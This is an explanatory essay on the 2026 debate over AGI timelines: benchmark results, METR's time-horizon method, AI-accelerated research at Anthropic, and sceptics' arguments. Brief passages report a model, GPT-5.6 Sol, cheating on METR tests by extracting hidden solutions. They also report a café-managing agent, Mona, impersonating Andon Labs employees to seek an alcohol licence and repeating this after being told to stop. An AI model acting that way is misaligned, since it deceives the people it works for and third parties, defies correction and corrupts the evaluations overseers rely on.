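ARC Prize said that it was not claiming Astra is AGI, although it saw meaningful progress towards generalisation. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system adapts to new problems, which is only one part of human intelligence. He confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Chen and his colleagues allow a general intelligence to have gaps, so one such failure wouldn't refute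 them, but a long list would count heavily against the claim that Astra matches people across the range of human abilities.

The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent machine shouldn't need to read the entire internet, or use vast computing power on the simplest question. The results on ARC-AGI-3 address only part of this objection. Astra learned its way around new environments in few actions, but it could do so only after an enormous training run. Whether that matters depends on what the definition of AGI is for. An employer may not care how much a system read before it could do the job, while a scientist studying intelligence might consider efficient learning the main thing to explain.

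Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, had been using Astra. He told Musser that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do on his own, and that it lacks a creative spark. This is a rather weak objection to the claim that AI has reached human level, because most people couldn't do everything Goertzel does. The objection is stronger if AGI must produce original ideas, which the *Nature* paper deliberately doesn't require.

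The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over several decades. These include Turing's conversation test and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. For both, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models instead of results for Astra. It also lists the Coffee Test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar home, and an employment test based on the jobs people do. The society says that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities proposed as signs of general intelligence. The missing results can't support a claim that Astra matches people on those abilities, or that it falls short.

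The scores OpenAI did report varied widely. Astra got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages don't show whether Astra is above or below human level, because that depends on how well people do on the same tasks. The society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped check it.

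There is a strong case that AI is general in its range. The same system can work on advanced mathematics, operate ordinary software and find its way through environments it has never seen, and Bach's and Goertzel's objections don't contradict that. If AGI means a machine that can make a serious attempt at most mental tasks, it is reasonable to say that it exists, and perhaps has for some years. The claim that Astra equals people goes further. To make that claim testable, Brockman or Huang would have to say which people it matches, on which tasks and how reliably, and neither has done so.

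## The view that AGI is a few years away

People who expect AGI within a few years can accept that Astra falls short of a person, because their case is based on how fast AI systems are improving. Measured abilities have risen at a fairly steady rate since 2019, and the money, computing power and research behind that rise are still growing. AI has also begun to do part of AI research, which may speed up further improvement. They argue that if all of this continues, companies will have systems that can do most remote work (work done at a computer) by about 2030.

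Demis Hassabis moved his estimate closer during 2026, to 2028 or 2029, but he doesn't expect today's systems to reach AGI just by getting larger. Tom's Guide reports that in April he named several unsolved problems: models don't keep learning from new experience, they lose track of information during long tasks, and they still make basic logical mistakes. His estimate therefore depends on researchers solving these problems soon.

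Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, gives an earlier date, but for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. "It seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all," he wrote in the autumn, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). thezvi thinks there is a somewhat less than even chance that a system able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless people deliberately slow things down.

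On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His request suggests he doesn't think the systems he worries about are decades away. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for an AI that can advance AI research.

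### How METR measures a time horizon

Much of the confidence in these dates comes from one chart. Most AI tests become too easy within a year or two, so scores from 2020 and 2026 usually come from different tests and are hard to compare. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by grading tasks by how long they take a skilled person. METR usually reports a model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time.

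The original suite had 170 tasks. One of the shortest, at three seconds, was to pick out a particular type of file from four file names. A 56-minute task was to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program to do it. An eight-hour task was to speed up a tool for testing financial trades by a factor of 30. Software scored every answer.

METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and timed each attempt. Each task typically has about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical review of the method. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half.

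Discarding failed attempts could substantially affect the recorded task lengths, because people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on the two sets of longer tasks. If the people who gave up would have needed the most time, the recorded lengths are too short. METR thinks they are more likely to be too long, because its contractors lacked the background knowledge of someone who does that work every day.

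Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and zero becomes one half. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, so h is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The other fitted number, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, the formula gives a model about a 35% chance of success on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon.

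A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long a model works. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people. Another common mistake is to read the 50% success rate, which is an average across tasks, as the chance of success on each one. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

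| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
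| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

The figures from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), a January update that enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. They are approximate because METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March. The Opus 4.6 figures come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

These points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means the horizon doubles at roughly regular intervals. The January update put the doubling time at 196 days for 2019 to 2025, which METR rounds to about seven months. The doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

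The faster rates depend partly on the choice of tasks. With the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. New tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5, which made the trend line steeper. In 2026, four months is still a common estimate of the recent doubling time, but the difference between three months and five is not well measured.

### From two working days to a working month

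A working month is about 160 hours, ten times Mythos Preview's 16 hours. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months if each doubling takes four months and 23 months if each takes seven. METR published the Mythos figure in May 2026, so AI would reach month-long tasks in about June 2027 at the faster rate, or April 2028 at the slower one. Kwa and colleagues made a similar calculation in 2025 and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

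This calculation is a large part of the case for AGI within a few years, but it uses a 50% success rate, and an employer would not hand over month-long projects to a system that fails at half of them. At 80% success, METR's figure for Mythos Preview was only 3 hours 6 minutes. Reaching 160 hours from there takes 5.7 doublings, which moves the dates to about April 2028 and September 2029. Neither date applies to someone who needs 99% reliability, which METR doesn't report because measuring it would take many more tasks.

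The tasks also come almost entirely from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and general computer use, with less robust data. METR found similar exponential trends, starting from very different levels. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

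Supporters of short timelines have a good reply to this objection. Suppose AI's horizon on some kind of office work is 100 times shorter than on software. Closing that gap would take 6.6 doublings, or 27 months at the faster rate and 47 at the slower one. AI would still reach month-long tasks in this kind of work, at 50% success, between 2029 and 2032. Someone who believes in the trend can therefore accept that AI is far worse at ordinary work than at programming and still expect AGI fairly soon. The reply depends on AI improving as quickly at ordinary, messy work as at programming, which is one of the main points that people who expect AGI later dispute.

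Finally, the starting point is uncertain. METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol then cheated so often, for instance by extracting hidden solutions, that its measured horizon was either 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR trusts neither figure.

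An error in the starting point would matter less than the choice of growth rate, though. If Mythos Preview's true horizon were 8 or 32 hours, the date for month-long tasks would move by one doubling, or four to seven months. Switching between the two growth rates moves it by ten months. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope of the line than in any single model's position on it, because a task suite that is too easy or too hard raises or lowers all the models' measured horizons together.

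### Why the trend might continue

People who extend a straight line on a chart need a reason to think that its causes will last. One cause is money. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and chips, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and customers now pay enough for AI to fund a good part of the next round of spending. Another cause is better methods, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

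METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. A 12-month outlook also gives more support to Kokotajlo's forecast of 2027 than to a forecast of 2029, which requires spending and methods to keep improving for years after those 12 months.

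Some of these trends can't last. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, calculated that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its mid-2026 rate, it would equal world GDP in 2028. The time horizon has no such obvious ceiling, but it depends on spending that can't keep growing indefinitely.

### When AI does AI research

The shortest timelines assume that progress will speed up, because an intelligence explosion would take longer if the current trend simply continued. If an AI model speeds up research, the next model arrives sooner. That model is better at research, so the one after it arrives sooner still.

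This feedback doesn't automatically make progress accelerate, because easy discoveries tend to come first. If each improvement needs twice as much research as the last, AI has to double the pace of research each time to keep improvements coming at the same intervals. So even if AI helps researchers, progress will accelerate only if that help grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.

The companies' figures measure different kinds of help. According to Wiblin, Anthropic says that its AI model, Claude, writes 80% of the company's code. Writing code is only part of research, which also involves deciding what to try and making sense of the results. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often AI agents complete research tasks on their own, grouped by how long OpenAI thinks a person would need. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from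 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March. At that low success rate, the length of task they could manage at least doubled in seven months, which fits METR's long-run trend and may exceed it. But they still performed far below the level METR's chart suggests, and their success varied with the type of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI says people are still central to its research.

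In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads the same data much less favourably. He calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after an adjustment for unclear assignments and faulty tools. At Google, the figure is about nine minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Agents' ability to occasionally finish long tasks seems to be improving faster than their dependability on short ones. Dependability matters a great deal to the feedback argument, because a researcher who has to check everything an agent does saves less time.

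Whether AI has sped up progress overall is a separate question, and the evidence on it changed in the autumn. Anthropic has defined a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold. It invited METR to check.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) gave a best guess that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The main evidence was an index that combines many test scores into one number. When METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released, scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5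 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed about 80% of it to AI.

If the causes simply add together, AI supplied 0.8 of the extra 1.0, slightly less than a doubling, and progress without its help would have run at about 1.2 times the old pace. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. METR's range is too wide to settle whether it has. Still, the August statement is now weak evidence that no doubling has happened.

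The new finding has serious weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and Infobae reports METR's caution that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. In quick polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. One person's faster work also doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

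Direct tests of research ability give more reason for caution. METR had six models try to shorten the training time in a public contest where volunteers train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per attempt. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, cut the time by about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, while each 1% cut made by people had cost roughly $2,500 in labor. Stronger models have appeared since.

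On 20 November METR published results from a suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Designing good experiments is central to research, so an AI that can't do it can speed researchers up but not replace them.

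### Forecasters with nothing to sell

People outside the AI companies give similar or earlier dates for AGI than company leaders do. Critics often say the leaders predict AGI soon to attract investors. That suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was examining its data, but it can't explain the outsiders' forecasts. Kokotajlo's organisation sells no AI models. METR gets most of its money from philanthropy and accepts free computing credits, but no money, from the major AI companies. Cotra has said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

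These forecasters are not fully independent of one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be. The AI Futures Project works one floor above METR, in a building that several AI safety groups share. Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board and, speaking for himself, has given some of the most alarming warnings of the autumn. Mother Jones describes the community as small, says other people dispute its premises, and notes that METR's access to Anthropic depends on the company's goodwill.

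Even so, METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate was well above that, and it led several of these forecasters to move their dates earlier.

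## The view that AGI is a decade or more away

Someone can accept that AI has sped up Anthropic's research and still not expect AGI before the late 2030s. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus think language models are the wrong approach. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued in October 2025 that language models would lead to AGI, but only after about ten more years of work. Other doubters point out that passing a test is different from doing a job. People often conflate these arguments and treat a new result in mathematics or coding as evidence against all of them, when it may count against only one.

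### The wrong kind of machine

LeCun objects that language models learn from text, which leaves out much about the physical world. This is partly because people seldom write down what everyone knows, such as what happens to a cup when you push it off a table. Children learn this by watching and handling things, long before they can read. LeCun thinks planning depends on such knowledge, because planning means imagining what an action would lead to. He proposes instead a world model that learns largely from video and other sensory data, predicts the consequences of actions in outline, and uses those predictions to choose what to do.

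How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. LEAP's covers only non-physical occupations, so a system could meet it without being able to handle objects. LeCun can answer that office work needs planning too, but recent evidence on that point is against him. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that AI agents became much better at long programming projects in late 2025 with no visible progress on world models. The best explanation he has found is more data, computing power and reinforcement learning. He can't see the companies' unpublished work, but anyone who took LeCun's argument to rule out long projects on a computer was wrong. LeCun's argument about the physical world still stands, since none of these results involved handling objects.

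AI models have improved predictably with more data and computing power, a pattern known as scaling laws. Marcus also argues that this is only an observed pattern and can end, as he says a similar one in computer chips did. In the October 2025 talk that R&D World reported, he cited Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as signs that scaling was fading.

That claim has held up poorly. GPT-5 disappointed the public, but Wiblin notes that it was exactly on trend. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, has risen two to three times as fast since September 2024 as in the two years before, although other ways of reading the data show a smaller acceleration. Making models larger also still seems to help. Anthropic's Mythos, which is rumoured in the industry to be about five times as large as the company's earlier models, brought six months' worth of progress in three. Marcus could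 fairly say that much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning rather than scale, but in that case researchers got past the obstacle without giving up language models.

Marcus also argues, as he did against Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, that models often fail outside their training. He says he wrote about the problem in 1998, and he blames the models' design. R&D World quotes him as saying that the mind has parts that work in different ways, while a language model only predicts sequences. He would combine specialised components, and his favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, a DeepMind program that only predicts the structure of molecules. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has publicly praised Marcus for seeing the limits of language models early, although Sutton's best-known essay argued that brute computing power wins in the end.

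A strong version of this claim is now hard to defend. In early 2025 the leading models scored below 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that most people can solve. By September 2026 Astra was doing well on the test's successor, ARC-AGI-3. Agents also write and run ordinary programs when they need an exact answer, which is already a kind of hybrid. A weaker version can still be defended, that models handle new situations less dependably than people and fail in places that are hard to predict. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, still expects at least one blatant error per hour of conversation with a leading model (Wiblin, 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*).

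### Each extra nine

Karpathy doesn't think the method is wrong. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Patel that the remaining problems were solvable but difficult. Fortune (2025) reported that the interview shocked the technology world, where many people had been calling 2025 the year of agents.

Karpathy said you wouldn't hire an agent as an intern, because it couldn't operate a computer properly and wouldn't remember what you told it. A model starts every session in the same state. People seem to turn the day's events into lasting knowledge while they sleep, and he saw nothing equivalent in language models.

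He had also just written a small ChatGPT clone, about 8,000 lines of code, and found that agents were little help. He had written his own routine to keep eight chips in step, but the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They wrote code well when it was common on the internet but struggled with code that nobody had written before. Since AI research needs a lot of new code, he doubted that agents would soon speed up that research dramatically.

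Patel asked Karpathy why he expected this to take ten years rather than one or fifty. Karpathy answered that he had watched predictions in the field for about 15 years, and that when he averaged it all out, "it just feels like a decade to me". He presented the figure as an intuition based on his experience.

Part of that experience came from Tesla, where he led the self-driving work for five years. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one "nine" of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. He found that each nine took about as much work as the one before, and his team got through two or three nines in those five years.

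A simple calculation shows why the extra nines matter. Suppose a job has 50 steps, each depending on the last, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. Its chance of finishing the job correctly is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

At 99.9% per step, the chance is:

0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

An agent that is almost perfect at each step would therefore fail at nearly four jobs in ten. Cutting its error rate per step by a factor of ten would reduce that to one in twenty.

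The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody catches them. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its own mistakes, its effective accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9% and its overall success rate from 61% to 95%, even though it makes mistakes just as often. Programming suits self-correction because a faulty program often crashes or fails a test, but an email that gives a supplier the wrong delivery date produces no error message. An agent may also approve its own mistake because it checks the work with the same misunderstanding that caused it.

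Errors aren't independent in practice. If every task were a chain of equally risky steps, a model's 80% time horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found a bigger gap. The most likely reason is that models always fail at some tasks and always succeed at others of similar length, as METR saw with GPT-5. Retrying fixes random errors, but it doesn't help when the model can't do the task.

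The march of nines is compatible with very fast progress, even though it sounds slow. In the simple model above, each nine cuts the error rate to a tenth, so the agent can finish jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success. If every nine takes the same time, the length of those jobs grows exponentially, as it does on METR's chart. Two or three nines in five years is one every 20 to 30 months, close to the 23 months that a tenfold increase takes on METR's long-run trend.

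Driving and programming are too different for that match to prove much, and Karpathy wasn't sure of his own count. Still, the match suggests that someone can accept both the nines and the chart. People who accept both could still disagree about how many nines a job needs and whether the recent pace will last.

Patel also doubted that self-driving cars were a good guide. He said self-driving teams spent years on basic perception, which language models now provide with little extra work, and that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed about the cost but was less sure about perception, because he thought the models still had many gaps in their understanding.

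Some of his complaints soon went out of date. He changed his mind about coding agents within two months, and models such as Astra can now operate ordinary software. His complaint about memory has held up better. Wiblin saw no progress on learning from experience while agents were improving so much. The notes that agents write to themselves help, but agents still rely on them much as a worker with amnesia would rely on a very good notebook.

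### Work with no answer key

The third argument is that most jobs are unlike the tasks AI companies train on. 80,000 Hours (2025) contrasts making an accurate diagnosis, which AI can already do, with guiding a patient through six months of treatment as her needs change. Guiding treatment requires knowing the patient's history, learning from what happens, and coordinating with other people. It is also hard to say afterwards whether a different decision would have been better.

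That last difficulty affects training directly, because reinforcement learning needs a result to reward. Even in mathematics the method is crude, since it reinforces every step a model took to reach a right answer, including the mistaken ones. Karpathy described this to Patel as "sucking supervision through a straw", because the model has to learn about every step from a single result. In mathematics, an enormous number of quick attempts makes up for this. Ord gives running a café as the opposite case, since an AI learning this way would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it could run one profitably.

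Several groups have tried to measure how AI copes with this kind of work. Wiblin collected their results as they stood in early July 2026:

| Trial | What the AI had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Single, well-specified tasks from 44 professions | Graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $10,000; a good human player could make over $60,000 |
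| AA-Briefcase | A month of office work, with thousands of untidy files | The best model met every requirement on about 3% of tasks |
| AI Village | Real projects, such as raising money or holding an event | $2,000 for charity; 23 people at an event in a park |
| Café in Stockholm | Manage a real café | Bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |
| Shop in San Francisco | Manage a real shop | Bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months |

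The GDPval result contradicts the common sceptical claim that AI can't match professionals at professional tasks. When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, the best models beat people only about 40% of the time. AI graders have since replaced the human ones and may be more generous, but Wiblin points out that less than a year earlier, AI graders still preferred the human answers. The test's more important limit is that somebody has already decided what the task is and written it down clearly, which is often the hard part of a real job.

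The poor AA-Briefcase result is difficult to interpret because a single omission counts as failure. If a task had 50 separate requirements, a model that met each of them 93% of the time would meet them all only about 3% of the time, yet it would still be useful as an assistant to a person, though a poor replacement for one.

The startup Andon Labs runs the shop and the café. Its founders signed a three-year lease for the shop and gave an AI agent called Luna a corporate credit card and internet access, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices, as Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes. People do the physical work, and Fortune (2026) reports that the shop's two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay. The lead agent in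 each business passes jobs such as purchasing and customer messages to other agents. The café's lead agent also advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers.

The café's agent, Mona, arranged electricity and broadband and managed two baristas over a messaging service. It also made up the floor plan for an outdoor seating application, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them, and sometimes missed the deadline for ordering the day's food. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence. When someone caught this and told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. Luna handled most daily business adequately but did almost no long-term planning.

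The losses are weak evidence because no human manager ran the same shop with the same money for comparison, most of the money went on San Francisco rent, and many new cafés fail under human owners too. The kinds of mistakes are more informative. A new manager might order the wrong things once, but most would stop after a correction and would wonder fairly early whether the business could ever cover its rent.

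Open-ended research is the messy work that matters most to short timelines, and the evidence there is thinner. Anthropic looked at past decisions by its own researchers. Mythos proposed a better direction 64% of the time when the researchers thought they had taken a wrong turn, but only 20% of the time when they thought they had chosen well. Wiblin adds that AI models judged which direction was better. In November, METR found that none of the AI-designed evaluations in its trial were useful, which suggests the same weakness. AI does much better when someone supplies a precise question. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry by trying possible approaches one by one until one succeeded.

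The most serious reply to this argument is that training on tasks with checkable answers may also improve performance on tasks without them. If that spillover is strong, companies can reach human-level performance on messy work by doing more of the training they already do, but if it is weak, they will get AI that is superhuman at programming and still mediocre at running a small business. Wiblin says that nobody has published good evidence on how large the spillover is, and that no existing test can show whether AI is improving faster on messy or tidy work.

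AI agents have certainly improved somewhat. In Vending-Bench's simulation, a typical profit rose from about $500 to $9,500 in a year. Agents in the AI Village used to forget what they were doing, but now they mostly plan too much and do too little. Stronger models have appeared since July, so the table may understate what the best systems can do. But none of these trials showed an AI running a real business at a profit.

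### Ord's case for a broad forecast

Ord shares several of these doubts, but he mainly argues that nobody should be confident about the date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he gives a median date of 2038 and an 80% range from three years to a hundred. His forecast is for "transformative AI", which he defines as AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Most definitions of AGI are less demanding, so his date and Hassabis's 2028 or 2029 could both be right.

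Ord argues that well-informed people disagree widely, and that a forecaster who gives a narrow range has to assume most of the others are wrong. Even people known for predicting early dates give wide ranges. When Ord wrote the essay in March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI to match top experts at nearly all mental tasks. But he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then, and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050.

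One weakness in this argument is that some experts are answering a different question, or formed their views before the latest models appeared. Including their forecasts makes the range too wide and the median too late. The range would still be wide without them, though, since Kokotajlo's own range covered more than two decades.

Ord also thinks AGI could take a long time because, although AI keeps mastering new benchmarks, nobody knows whether one more layer of ability remains or ten. In his interview with Wiblin (2026), he said that mathematicians once spent about half their time on numerical calculation. Calculators took over that work, software later took over most of the algebra, and mathematicians moved on to harder things. If AI takes over proofs, people may still have to choose the questions and invent new branches of mathematics. Someone who expects AGI soon can reply that AI now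 masters new benchmarks within a year or two, so even several more layers needn't take a decade.

Limits on computing power are a firmer reason to expect a later date. Companies have increased computing power by spending more and by taking chips that would have gone to other uses, a source that will also run out. Wiblin expects AI to be using a huge share of the world's chip production by 2030, after which growth would have to slow. This helps explain why a forecaster can think AGI quite likely by 2030 and still see a substantial chance that it takes until 2050, since each later year is less likely to produce AGI if the years of fastest growth don't.

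Ord thinks an intelligence explosion is credible but unlikely. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says that the timeline might not change very much even if programming became instantaneous, because researchers also have to work out what to build. If programming took up half of their time, removing it would at most double their pace. Even an AI that could do everything a researcher does might not accelerate progress if the problems get harder quickly enough. Research also needs chips for experiments, and more researchers, human or AI, would have to share them. Wiblin notes that Anthropic's research staff has grown from tens to thousands without a comparable rise in the speed of progress.

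Ord said this in July, four months before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. The estimate is evidence against the view that AI's help would make little difference. It doesn't show that the speed-up can sustain itself, because a single doubling could also happen if AI had taken over the programming and left the harder parts of research to people. A second doubling would be much harder to explain that way, since AI already writes most of the company's code.

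## The view that AGI is too vague to have a date

Toby Ord gives a wide range of dates because he thinks the evidence can't narrow it. Other critics object to the question itself. Some say we would learn little from a date for AGI even if somebody knew it, because no single level of ability will suddenly change the world. Others say the term has no fixed meaning, so AGI can't be given a date.

### No explosion to mark the day

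The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the more moderate case in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which made sense as the goal of the Manhattan Project because the explosion left no doubt that the scientists had succeeded, and because the bomb changed the war and world politics almost at once. They think AGI will have neither property.

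They expect its economic effects to take decades, because companies have to build useful products, train staff and reorganise work, and governments have to write new rules. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and it was remarkable because it lasted so long. As machines make some tasks cheap, workers will move to tasks that machines can't yet do, so "most economically valuable work" won't stay the same for long.

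Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. Capability is what a system can do when given a well-specified task, while power is its ability to change the world around it, which depends on what people allow. However much an AI knows about medicine, it can't do a medical researcher's job unless people let it run experiments on patients. In the smaller case of the San Francisco shop, Luna could spend money only because Andon Labs gave it a corporate credit card. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have strong reasons to supervise AI closely, which looks a little optimistic given that Andon Labs handed over the card before any model had shown it could run a shop well.

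A reader of the online post *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* asked when humans first became able to design a moon rocket. The usual answer is the 1960s. One could also say the Stone Age, because people already had the brains and lacked only the right surroundings, or say that humans still can't, because nobody alone in a room with a notepad could produce a working design. Anyone who asks when AI will be "able" to do a job must also decide how much help and equipment to assume.

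Narayanan and Kapoor think people will recognise AGI only in hindsight, because people care about its expected effects, and nobody can observe those on the day a company finishes a model. The company can run benchmarks that day, but high scores don't guarantee that the model will do useful work.

The launch of Astra fits their prediction that declaring AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on. Brockman's announcement gave companies no reason to reorganise that Astra's test results hadn't already given them.

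Their case is weaker on AI that improves itself. They expect the need for real-world data, the cost of computing and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas to limit any speed-up, but they admit they could be wrong and want early warning systems. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that it expects a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems that overcome such obstacles. The start of that loop would be a real threshold, whatever it was called. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed makes such a loop harder to dismiss than it was in May 2025.

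Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that one very demanding threshold would matter. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they joined Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors in defining "strong AGI" as AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as the best people, and does virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. All five agreed that if someone built and deployed this within a decade, the results would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this will happen because they think such a system would have to learn slowly from the real world. So their claim is narrower than their title suggests. They think the thresholds companies are likely to announce won't be turning points, which is easier to defend than claiming that no threshold could be.

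### A word that suits whoever uses it

*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) calls the term a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. It argues that definitions of AGI mostly suit the financial interests of the organisations trying to build it, or the beliefs of a fringe movement. Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no one-sentence definition. A leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft precisely defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

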